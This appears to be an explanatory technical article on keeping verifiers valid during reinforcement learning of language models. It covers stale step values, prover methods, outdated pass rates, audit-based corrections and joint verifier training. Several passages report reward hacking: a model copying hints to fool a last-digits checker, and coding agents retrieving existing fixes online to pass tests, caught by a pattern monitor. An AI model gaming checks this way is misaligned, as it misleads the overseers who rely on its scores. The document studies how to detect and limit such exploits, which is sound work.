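A rising pass rate can conceal a decline in the verifier's ability to detect errors. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions throughout, while the policy's accuracy rises from 50% to 80% and the verifier's true negative rate falls from 0.68 to 0.17. The share of accepted solutions that are wrong still falls from 25% to 18%, because there are fewer wrong solutions to accept. Someone who checked only accepted solutions would see an improvement, although the verifier now misses most errors. If the true negative rate had stayed at 0.68, the share of accepted solutions that are wrong would have fallen to 8%.

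However, the study compared different fixed models outside training, so it doesn't show that one policy's errors would change in the same way during a training run. In the example above, the stronger generator also came from the same family as the verifier, and the two may share blind spots. Tidy reasoning shouldn't affect an answer checker that uses a reference, because the checker doesn't process the reasoning. Gupta and Joshi treat the effect as a hypothesis for verifiers that use a reference answer.

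The evidence from training is stronger for learned step scores. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a process reward model (PRM) trained on 10,000 rollouts from the initial policy and then used to train later versions. The policy's PRM score kept rising on validation tasks, while its real success rate peaked and then fell. The paper attributes this to the policy drifting too far from the PRM's training data. But the policy was learning to maximise the PRM's scores, so the run can't separate ordinary drift from exploitation of the PRM's errors. Retraining the verifier doesn't always help. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), naive updates during training drove a reward model's accuracy towards chance, and the policy did worse than with a frozen one.

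### When an old step value is wrong for the new policy

A step's value depends on the policy, so it can change even if the text and the verifier don't. Suppose an early policy has a 25% chance of solving the jacket problem, both at the start and after the first two steps, and writes the tax as 0.6 and as 6 equally often. After more training, its chance of solving the problem from either point is 90%, it usually checks its results, and it has become good at decimals.

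| Step | Early value | Early advantage | Later value | Later advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the tax as 0.6 | 0.05 | −0.20 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Gives the tax as 6 | 0.45 | +0.20 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| Starts with the single multiplier, 2.475 | 0.10 | −0.15 | 0.96 | +0.06 |

The early policy got nearly every answer wrong after the false tax, but the later policy corrects the error 70% of the time. A label marking the rollout as likely to fail from there is therefore now wrong. A label marking the arithmetic as false is still right, because 10% of 60 isn't 0.6. The step's advantage happens to be the same for both policies, because the chance of success before the step has risen as much as the chance after it. The change is more harmful for the sound multiplier, whose advantage was negative for the early policy and is positive for the later one. Training on the old label would discourage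 a step that now helps. Sampling more completions from the early policy would reduce the noise in that label but wouldn't make it more accurate for the later policy.

### Progress measured by another policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, proposed measuring steps with a separate policy, which they call the prover. At the time, by their account, automatically labelled PRMs had improved on outcome rewards by only 1–2% in reinforcement learning. Their method gives step a, taken after the text s, an effective reward of

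$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

Here π is the policy being trained, and Q^π is the value of a step under π, estimated by a rollout's outcome reward. A^μ is the step's advantage under the prover μ, and α is the weight on that advantage.

Using the current policy as its own prover would change only the size of the expected update, because outcome-based training already favours steps with a positive advantage under that policy. A very strong prover succeeds after good and bad steps alike, and a very weak one fails after both, so their advantages are near zero and neither helps. Setlur and colleagues also found that using a strong prover's step values as rewards, instead of its advantages, produced policies that only rephrased the question. A strong prover is as likely to solve a problem after it is restated as before, so the restatement earns a high value without making progress.

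A convenient range of provers comes from sampling a policy K times and keeping a correct answer if there is one. If the policy succeeds from a step with probability q, this best-of-K prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. The jacket example gives these values:

| Prover | After a tax of 0.6 | After a tax of 6 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early policy | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Early policy, best of 4 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
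| Early policy, best of 100 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Later policy | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Later policy, best of 4 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Sampling four answers makes the early policy better at separating the two steps, but makes the later policy almost useless for separating them. Because the early policy can't repair the mistake, it separates the steps better than the later policy does, which is how a weak prover can help a stronger model.

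The paper's main theorem gives a lower bound on how much one small update improves the policy. The bound depends on two quantities:

$$\text{Var}_{a \sim \pi}\big[A^{\mu}(s,a)\big] \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[A^{\mu}(s,a)\,A^{\pi}(s,a)\big]$$

The variance measures how well the prover distinguishes the steps that the current policy writes. It plays much the same role as reward variance in Razin and colleagues' results. The expected product measures whether the same steps help both the prover and the policy. The proof assumes exact values and a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every choice.

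Both conditions depend on the current policy. If the early policy serves as the prover for the later one, it distinguishes the two tax calculations well but penalises the multiplier, which the later policy can use. A fixed prover can therefore remain helpful for some steps after it has become misleading for others.

Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on competition maths. They also trained a verifier to predict the prover's advantages. Adding its scores to outcome rewards improved test accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards alone, and training reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the samples. The provers were the original 2-billion and 9-billion models, kept fixed throughout. The policies overtook both provers within a few updates, but the scores continued to help, and the smaller prover worked better for both policies.

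Because the prover is fixed, a step's advantage under the original 2-billion-parameter model stays the same however much the policy learns. The verifier trained to predict that advantage can still become less accurate on unfamiliar outputs. The researchers expected an updated prover to do even better, but they didn't test this.

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) later tested the method on a path-finding puzzle with ten branches of ten nodes each, which Qwen2.5-1.5B never solved at the start. Provers built from two models that solved the puzzle about 65% and 85% of the time gave non-zero advantages for about 50% and 60% of steps, respectively, early in training. The policy still never solved the puzzle, and it often ended up repeating characters or words.

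Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers disagreed too much with the policy about which steps were useful. This is hard to check because a policy that never succeeds has an advantage of zero at every step, leaving nothing to compare. They also had to write their own version of the method because no official code was available. Their version worked on a smaller puzzle with three branches of three nodes, which the model solved about 20% of the time at first, but ordinary outcome-based training worked there too. Adding puzzles with five branches of five nodes to the training mix eventually let the model solve the large puzzle with outcome rewards alone. A prover that is useful for one policy may therefore be useless for another, even if it can solve the task and tell some steps apart.

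### Pass rates that go out of date

Training programs often store pass rates to choose prompts the policy sometimes solves. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, measured how long these estimates stay accurate. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on GSM8K and tracked 1,495 training problems, sampling 32 answers to each at 14 points in the run. The average pass rate rose from 0.66 to 0.80.

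At the start, 270 problems had a medium pass rate, between 0.375 and 0.625. At the end, only 56 of them (21%) were still in that range, and 104 others had entered it. The order of the problems from easy to hard changed much less. The rank correlation between the first and last estimates was 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order.

Some of the turnover is sampling noise. With 32 answers, a problem whose true pass rate is 0.5 falls outside the medium range about 11% of the time, and problems near the edges do so more often. Noise is a larger concern for the paper's finding that 53% of the problems changed direction at least once, becoming easier and then harder or the reverse. This count ignores changes smaller than 0.125, but at a pass rate of 0.5 the difference between two estimates also has a standard error of 0.125. When Li and colleagues ignored changes smaller than 0.25, only 5%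 of the problems had changed direction.

A simple model helps explain why the order lasts longer than the pass rates. Each problem has its own difficulty, and the policy's ability adds the same amount to the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), on every problem that uses a given skill. If ability rises by 2, pass rates of 0.20 and 0.50 become 0.65 and 0.88. The stored pass rates are then badly wrong, but the first problem is still harder. The order can change when the policy improves at one skill and not another, for instance if it learns decimals but still struggles with geometry.

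*FADE* (Duncun, Ellison and colleagues, 2026) separates the model's ability from the difficulty of each problem. In its GRPO run on a large collection of maths problems, earlier pass rates stopped predicting current ones within about 100 steps, while the difficulty order of problems within a skill stayed correlated for hundreds. A training run that uses 256 of 100,000 prompts at each step needs about 390 steps to go through them all, so a typical stored pass rate is out of date before its prompt comes up again. Keeping a running average for each prompt can't solve this, because an average weighted towards recent results is noisy enough to scramble the order, and one that gives more weight to older results reflects the ability of an earlier policy.

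Re-measuring every prompt takes a lot of compute. Eight new rollouts for each of 100,000 prompts would take as much generation as 390 training steps with groups of eight. *SPEED-RL* (2025) also objects to full re-estimation, because generating rollouts already takes most of the training time.

Outdated pass rates don't always do much harm. Li and colleagues tested a fixed curriculum that ordered all the training problems from easy to hard by their initial pass rates. At step 5,500, the next 500 problems had an average pass rate of 0.40 by the old estimates, but the actual average was 0.56. The curriculum's best test accuracy still averaged 65.2% over three seeds, compared with 64.4% for ordinary GRPO and 64.5% for a method that kept selecting medium-difficulty problems using fresh estimates.

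A problem whose pass rate moves from 0.40 to 0.56 remains useful, since the chance that eight rollouts all score alike is below 2% at either rate. The same error in log-odds would matter more for an easy problem. If the pass rate rises from 0.80 to about 0.88, that chance goes from 17% to about 37%, and further increases in the pass rate can remove most of the group's potential signal. The small differences in accuracy also call for caution because they come from one small model and one benchmark, and the researchers chose the best checkpoints by their test scores.

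A prompt's pass rate stays out of date longer when the program stops using the prompt. *Actor-Curator* (2026) notes that a program gets feedback only on the problems it selects. If the program drops a prompt after eight early failures, the stored pass rate stays at zero even if the policy could later solve the prompt half the time.

Replaying old rollouts can cause a related mistake. A stored solution that reaches 198 is still correct, but its advantage depends on how often the policy passes. If it was the only pass in a group of eight, its advantage was +2.65. With seven passes in the group, it would be +0.38, so reusing the old value would give the solution seven times too much weight. The update also uses the policy's probability of writing the solution, which will usually have changed too.

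### Criticism written for an earlier model

Written feedback can become less useful while remaining accurate. The message "Step 3: 10% of 60 is 6, not 0.6" still describes the old jacket rollout correctly, but it is of little use to a policy that no longer makes this mistake. Other feedback may become useful only later, such as advice to combine the factors into one multiplier, which might not help a policy while it is poor at decimals. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) gives both possibilities as reasons to keep training the critic, the model that writes the feedback, as the policy changes.

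A frozen critic writes new messages for new outputs, but its choice of what to criticise can still suit the mistakes of an earlier policy. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) reports that freezing the critic during agent training made its criticism clearly less useful as the policy improved. The paper measures usefulness by how much the policy's result improves after the policy receives the message, which is a better test here than whether the message sounds convincing or is true.

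A fixed critic can still help training despite that decline. Wu and Raghunathan kept their verifier fixed while training the generator in a revision loop, and the generator's first attempts still improved. A critic with more knowledge than the policy may remain useful for a long time, especially if the remaining mistakes resemble those it learned to explain.

### Which stored results survive

The table applies when the task and the verifier stay the same while the policy changes. Exact results about a fixed output remain valid, but estimates of what a policy will do need checking against the current policy.

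| Stored result | After the policy changes |
|---|---|
| Exact test result or proof check for a fixed output | Still valid |
| Location of the first false statement in a fixed rollout | Still valid if it was right |
| Learned verifier's score for a fixed output | The score is no less accurate for that output, but may not show how well the verifier judges new ones |
| Verifier's error rates | May change with the kinds of output |
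| Share of rejections that are mistakes | Changes with the policy's accuracy, even at fixed error rates |
| Rollout's advantage | Needs recalculating from current pass rates |
| Step value under the earlier policy | Still describes that policy, but can be wrong for the current one |
| Step advantage under a fixed prover | Still describes the prover, but may no longer help the policy |
| Prompt's pass rate | Can become outdated within about 100 steps |
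| Order of prompts by difficulty | Often lasts longer, especially within one skill |
| Written criticism of a fixed output | Still true if it was accurate, but may be more or less useful |

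## Keeping the verifier valid during training

A training program stores every prompt, rollout and verdict. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that no method can reliably detect a failing verifier from this record without some other information about which outputs are correct.

### What the training record can't show

The jacket rollout reaches 198 only because its two slips cancel out. Accepting it is correct if the designer wants correct totals, but a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning. Suppose two designers, one with each goal, each train a policy with the same answer checker, starting weights, prompts and random choices. The first batch of rollouts and its verdicts are identical in both runs, so both make the same update and produce the same second batch. The same holds for every later batch, so the training records match however long training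 continues, including gradients and token probabilities.

If two runs have the same record but only one contains false positives, a monitor that uses only the record must respond the same way to both. It therefore either raises a false alarm in the run without false positives or misses them in the other. If the monitor makes random choices, it is equally likely to raise an alarm in either run, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

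Knowing that some accepted outputs are wrong doesn't reveal which ones. For any accepted output, some set of true labels fits all the verdicts and makes the monitor wrong about that output at least half the time. The program also isn't guaranteed to discourage only the wrong outputs. Two sets of labels can swap the correct and wrong outputs, so an update that makes wrong outputs less probable if one set is true makes correct outputs less probable if the other is. A penalty for drifting from a reference model doesn't help, because it contains no information about correctness.

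The proof assumes a fixed verifier with no false negatives, so only accepted outputs are in doubt. Allowing false negatives would add possible sets of labels and would not solve the problem. More importantly, the proof assumes that the monitor has only the record. A monitor that knows arithmetic, and knows that the reasoning counts, can reject "10% of 60 is 0.6" because it can rule out one of the two sets of labels. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every task, but particular monitors can still work on particular tasks.

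An audit at the start of training can also be falsely reassuring. Moya and colleagues simulated policies that choose a single action, with a verifier that accepts some wrong actions. When 10% of accepted actions were wrong at the start, accuracy rose along with the reward. When half were wrong, accuracy fell throughout. At 30%, accuracy rose and then fell, so an early audit of that run would have found it improving.

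### Using audits to correct the update

An audit checks a sample of outputs with a more trusted source than the verifier, such as a person or a fuller set of tests. Moya and colleagues use the resulting labels in a method called projected audit correction. Let g be the change in the weights that raises the probability of acceptance fastest, and let h be the corresponding direction for the wrong outputs that the audits found. The corrected update is

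$$g - \lambda\left(h - \frac{g \cdot h}{\|g\|^2}\,g\right)$$

where λ sets the strength of the correction. The term in brackets is the part of h at right angles to g. Subtracting only this part leaves the growth in acceptance unchanged for a small step. If acceptance grows at the same rate and wrong outputs grow more slowly, correct outputs must grow faster by the same amount.

Suppose a policy has only two weights, with g = (2, 0) and h = (1, 1). The ordinary update raises total acceptance at a rate of 4, with 2 from correct outputs and 2 from wrong ones. The part of h at right angles to g is (0, 1), so with λ = 3 the corrected update is (2, −3). Total acceptance still rises at a rate of 4, but acceptance of correct outputs now rises at 5 and acceptance of wrong ones falls at 1. With λ = 1, acceptance of wrong outputs would still rise, but only at 1.

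The guarantee requires exact gradients, accurate audit labels and no false negatives. It also assumes that audits cover every kind of wrong output the policy produces, although partial coverage can work if the gradients from audited errors point in a similar direction to those from the rest. When audits are random, the program can divide each audited error's contribution by the probability that the error was selected. This gives the right direction on average, but the estimate is noisy when audits are rare. The correction also weakens if the policy has almost stopped producing correct outputs, because nearly all accepted outputs are then wrong, g and h point in nearly the same direction, and the projection removes almost everything.

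Moya and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The task was to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning but the correct last two digits, so copying the hint earned the reward. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mix of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the verifier accepts and 40% answers that it rejects.

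After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the program audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when it audited a quarter of them. Partial auditing had a large effect, but the setting was favourable because the policy had one obvious exploit that was common from the start, so even sparse audits found it often. An exploit that begins in one rollout in ten thousand could spread before any audit sampled it.

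### Retraining the verifier on trusted labels

A developer can also use audit labels to retrain the verifier. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a language-model judge on short strings that had wrongly won its approval. The average number of false positives in a GRPO run fell from 655 to 42 over ten seeds, and the retrained judges prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused. (The median fell only from 168 to 40, so a few disastrous runs account for much of the change in the average.)

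The new labels marked outputs containing these strings as wrong, but they covered only the strings already found. A fresh search turned up others that still fooled the retrained judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. This retraining therefore has to continue, with new labels each time, as the policy finds new exploits.

PRIME, a method from 2025, keeps retraining the PRM that produces its step scores on the policy's new rollouts. Gupta and Joshi cite it for the finding that a PRM trained only before reinforcement learning loses accuracy as the policy changes. PRIME needs no extra labels because it uses only the verdict on each final result, which the training program already has. However, the PRM also learns the outcome verifier's mistakes. The lucky jacket rollout would be labelled as a good example, which could raise the step scores of both its slips.

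Such updates don't always help, as the naive ones in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* showed. TANGO, also from 2025, trained a language model to write a judgement of each step and turned the judgements into step rewards. This training again used only final results. A later method keeps the joint training but doesn't use the judgements as rewards.

### Training the generator and verifier together

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, alternate between three kinds of training, typically in the proportions 9:3:1:

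1. The generator, which is the policy, learns from final results with ordinary GRPO.
2. The verifier comments on each step of a solution and gives an overall verdict. It earns a reward when the verdict agrees with the reference answer.
3. When the verifier correctly rejects a solution, the generator tries again from each point up to the first step that the verifier faulted, with the comments in its prompt. GRPO then compares the final results of the new attempts.

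The new information comes from the reference answers. Even without step labels, the verifier's accuracy in locating errors rose from 0.08 to 0.68 during training, with GPT-5 as the judge. The comments affect the weights only through new attempts that the answer checker scores, so a mistaken comment mostly wastes rollouts. When the researchers added the verifier's step scores to the reward, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 84.6% to 82.6%.

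The Qwen generator averaged 51.1% on five maths benchmarks when trained with STRIDE, compared with 46.1% with TANGO and 37.0% with GRPO. The Llama generator gained less, averaging 36.0% with STRIDE, 33.5% with TANGO and 32.3% with GRPO. The verifiers in STRIDE and TANGO improved at almost the same rate, so the gap between the two methods probably comes from how each uses the verifier's output.

It is less clear how much the generator gained from an up-to-date verifier. With a verifier frozen before any training, the generator scored 75.2% on MATH-500, barely above GRPO's 74.6%. It did better with verifiers frozen later, and best with one that kept training. But freezing a verifier earlier reduces how much it trains as well as how recent its examples are. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need a verifier with the same amount of training, but only on solutions from the original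 generator.

Joint training can also use signals from the environment. *ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to train a model both to write programs and to verify them. A program's behaviour when it runs is evidence that doesn't depend on the model's assessment of it.

### When the verifier supplies its own labels

Letting the verifier label the current outputs and then retraining on those labels would take even less effort. Chen and Pan (2026) tested this in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* with a model that creates images and judges how well an image matches its prompt. They used the model's judgement as the reward.

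One experiment compared a frozen judge with one that shared the weights being trained. The reference was a panel of three outside judges, each a model of human preference. With the frozen judge, the model's own scores rose while its score on GenEval, a test of how well images follow prompts, fell by 7.6 points. With the shared judge, the GenEval score fell by 9.4 points, because training the generator also changed the judge. The shared judge's ability to rank a fixed set of good and bad images fell from 0.812 to 0.630, where 0.5 is chance.

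The frozen judge's score on the fixed set stayed the same throughout, but its rank correlation with the outside judges on current images fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Chen and Pan therefore retrained the judge after every 2,000 training steps on current images that it had labelled itself, then froze it again. Agreement recovered briefly each time, but the peak fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds. If the judge misses that a cat faces the viewer instead of the window, its label for that image repeats the mistake, and retraining on that label can't correct it.

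The repair that worked for Chen and Pan was to let the judge change for the first 250 steps and then lock it. After that, a panel of outside judges scored about one rollout in 16, mostly ones on which the locked judge disagreed with a copy that kept changing. This did better than having outside judges score every rollout, on two benchmarks and with two generators.

These results concern image generators, and agreement with learned judges isn't the same as accuracy, but Gupta and Joshi report a similar pattern for text. In one training run that treated the policy's most common answer to a question as correct, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. When another study used the proof checker Lean to check the most common answer, training did almost as well as with true labels (35.40 against 35.56). *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*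 (2026) draws the same lesson for robots trained in simulation, where the simulator's own check decides whether a trial succeeded, even if the model reports that it has finished.

### Four verifiers for coding agents

The Qwen team at Alibaba makes the broadest case for changing verifiers in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). It argues that every verifier only approximates what people want, and that a stronger policy finds more of the gaps, so no fixed reward stays effective as the policy improves. The team built four verifiers for different kinds of coding work:

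| Task | Verifier | Source of new information |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing existing software | Tests, with a monitor that reviews the agent's actions | Running the code, and a model's review of recent runs |
| Building web pages | A judge that examines recordings of the page in use | The page's behaviour in a browser |
| Everyday work for engineers | A model that reads users' replies for approval or complaint | The users |
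| Writing a whole project | An agent that writes and runs its own tests | The specification, and running the code |

The clearest evidence about exploits comes from software fixing, where a test suite checks the final program but not how the agent produced it, so an agent can pass by finding the original fix online. In one set of training runs, agents retrieved an existing solution in only 4.3% of attempts, but 72.3% of those attempts passed, compared with 60.0% overall. Rewarding agents for passing would therefore tend to make retrieval more common.

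The monitor compares each agent's commands, file edits and network use with a list of suspicious patterns, and penalises any match. After each stretch of training, a reviewing model reads recent runs, mostly ones that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. The team then adds the patterns of recurring tricks to the list.

| Average over three software benchmarks | Without monitor | With monitor |
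|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged exploit | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a flagged exploit | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

With the monitor, the total pass rate fell by nearly eight points while the share of unflagged passes rose by 20 points. Judged by pass rate alone, the run without the monitor would have looked better.

The figures depend on the monitor, which labels passes as exploits both during training and in the results. A trick that isn't on its list counts as a clean pass. The comparison is between using a monitor and using none, with no test of a monitor whose list stays fixed, so it shows that monitoring helped but not how much the updates to the list contributed.

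The other verifiers give more limited support for the team's case. Judges that read only a web page's code and screenshots rewarded ever longer code. The judge that tested the page in a browser did not, and the policy trained with that judge scored higher. This supports choosing a better verifier, but that verifier could then stay fixed. For whole projects, the team revised the evaluating agent's instructions by hand. The agent's success rate at picking the best of up to four attempts rose from 57.9% with the first version to 67.4% with the fourth, then fell to 59.6% with a more detailed fifth. The proposal that this agent should evolve along with the policy is still untested.

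A fixed reward can stay effective when a task has an exact check. If the designer only wants a correct sum, an accurate answer checker remains valid however good the policy becomes. The claim that no fixed reward stays effective is therefore too broad, but it is much stronger for judges, rubrics and incomplete tests, where a policy can earn rewards without doing what the designer wanted.

### The cost of a moving target

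Replacing the verifier changes the pass rate even if the policy stays the same, so Moya and colleagues exclude such changes from their analysis. Suppose a policy is right 60% of the time, and its verifier accepts every correct output and half of the wrong ones, which gives a pass rate of 80%. The policy then improves to 70%, and the developer installs a stricter verifier that accepts every correct output but only 10% of wrong ones. The pass rate falls to 73%, so the policy appears to have become worse.

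The developer can correct for this by running the new verifier on stored outputs from the earlier policy. It would accept 64% of them, and comparing that with 73% shows the improvement. Rerunning the verifier takes little compute for an answer checker but can take a lot for an agent that must build and test a whole project. The developer must also keep the outputs and everything the verifier needs to check them, such as the original software environment.

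Changing the verifier version can also affect the weight updates. If a GRPO program scored half of a group with the old verifier and half with the new one, some of the differences in score between rollouts would come from the verifiers. The program therefore has to use a single version for each group and rescore any replayed rollouts. Updating the verifier less often makes results easier to compare but gives the policy longer to exploit each version.

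### What to log

Each verdict needs a verifier version attached. The version should cover everything that can change a result, including the code, model weights, judge's instructions, tests, monitored patterns and answer-extraction settings. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of correct answers, all rewritten in equivalent forms. Recording only the checker's name would have hidden that difference. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (2026), which concerns tests rather than training, also records which earlier checks each check came from and lists any requirement that the verifier can't observe.

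The error rates must be estimated from the current policy's outputs, by auditing both accepted and rejected rollouts. Suppose the verifier accepts 800 of 1,000 rollouts. The developer audits 100 random accepted rollouts and finds 10 wrong, then audits 100 random rejected ones and finds 20 correct. Across the full batch, this implies about 80 wrong outputs among the accepted and 40 correct ones among the rejected, so about 760 outputs are correct and 240 are wrong. The false positive rate is then about 80/240, or 33%, and the false negative rate is about 40/760, or 5%. Auditing only the accepted rollouts would have shown that about 10% of them were wrong, which is not enough to calculate either rate.

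Random selection matters for these estimates. Qwen's reviewers look mainly at runs that passed or triggered the monitor, which is a good way to find new exploits but would give biased error rates unless the program also recorded each run's chance of selection. Small samples also leave a lot of uncertainty, since the true error rate could be as high as 3% even if 100 audited outputs contain no errors.

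The developer also needs a fixed set of audited outputs, including known exploits, to run through every new version of the verifier. This set must stay out of the verifier's training data, or its score will overstate the verifier's accuracy. In Chen and Pan's experiment, the fixed set revealed the damage to the shared judge but gave no sign that the frozen one was going stale. Reading the two measurements together helps to find the cause:

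| Accuracy on the fixed set | Accuracy on current outputs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | No sign of a problem in the outputs sampled |
| Steady | Falling | The policy's outputs have changed |
| Falling | Falling | The verifier has become worse, and the outputs may have changed too |
| Falling | Steady | An update has helped with current outputs at the expense of older kinds |
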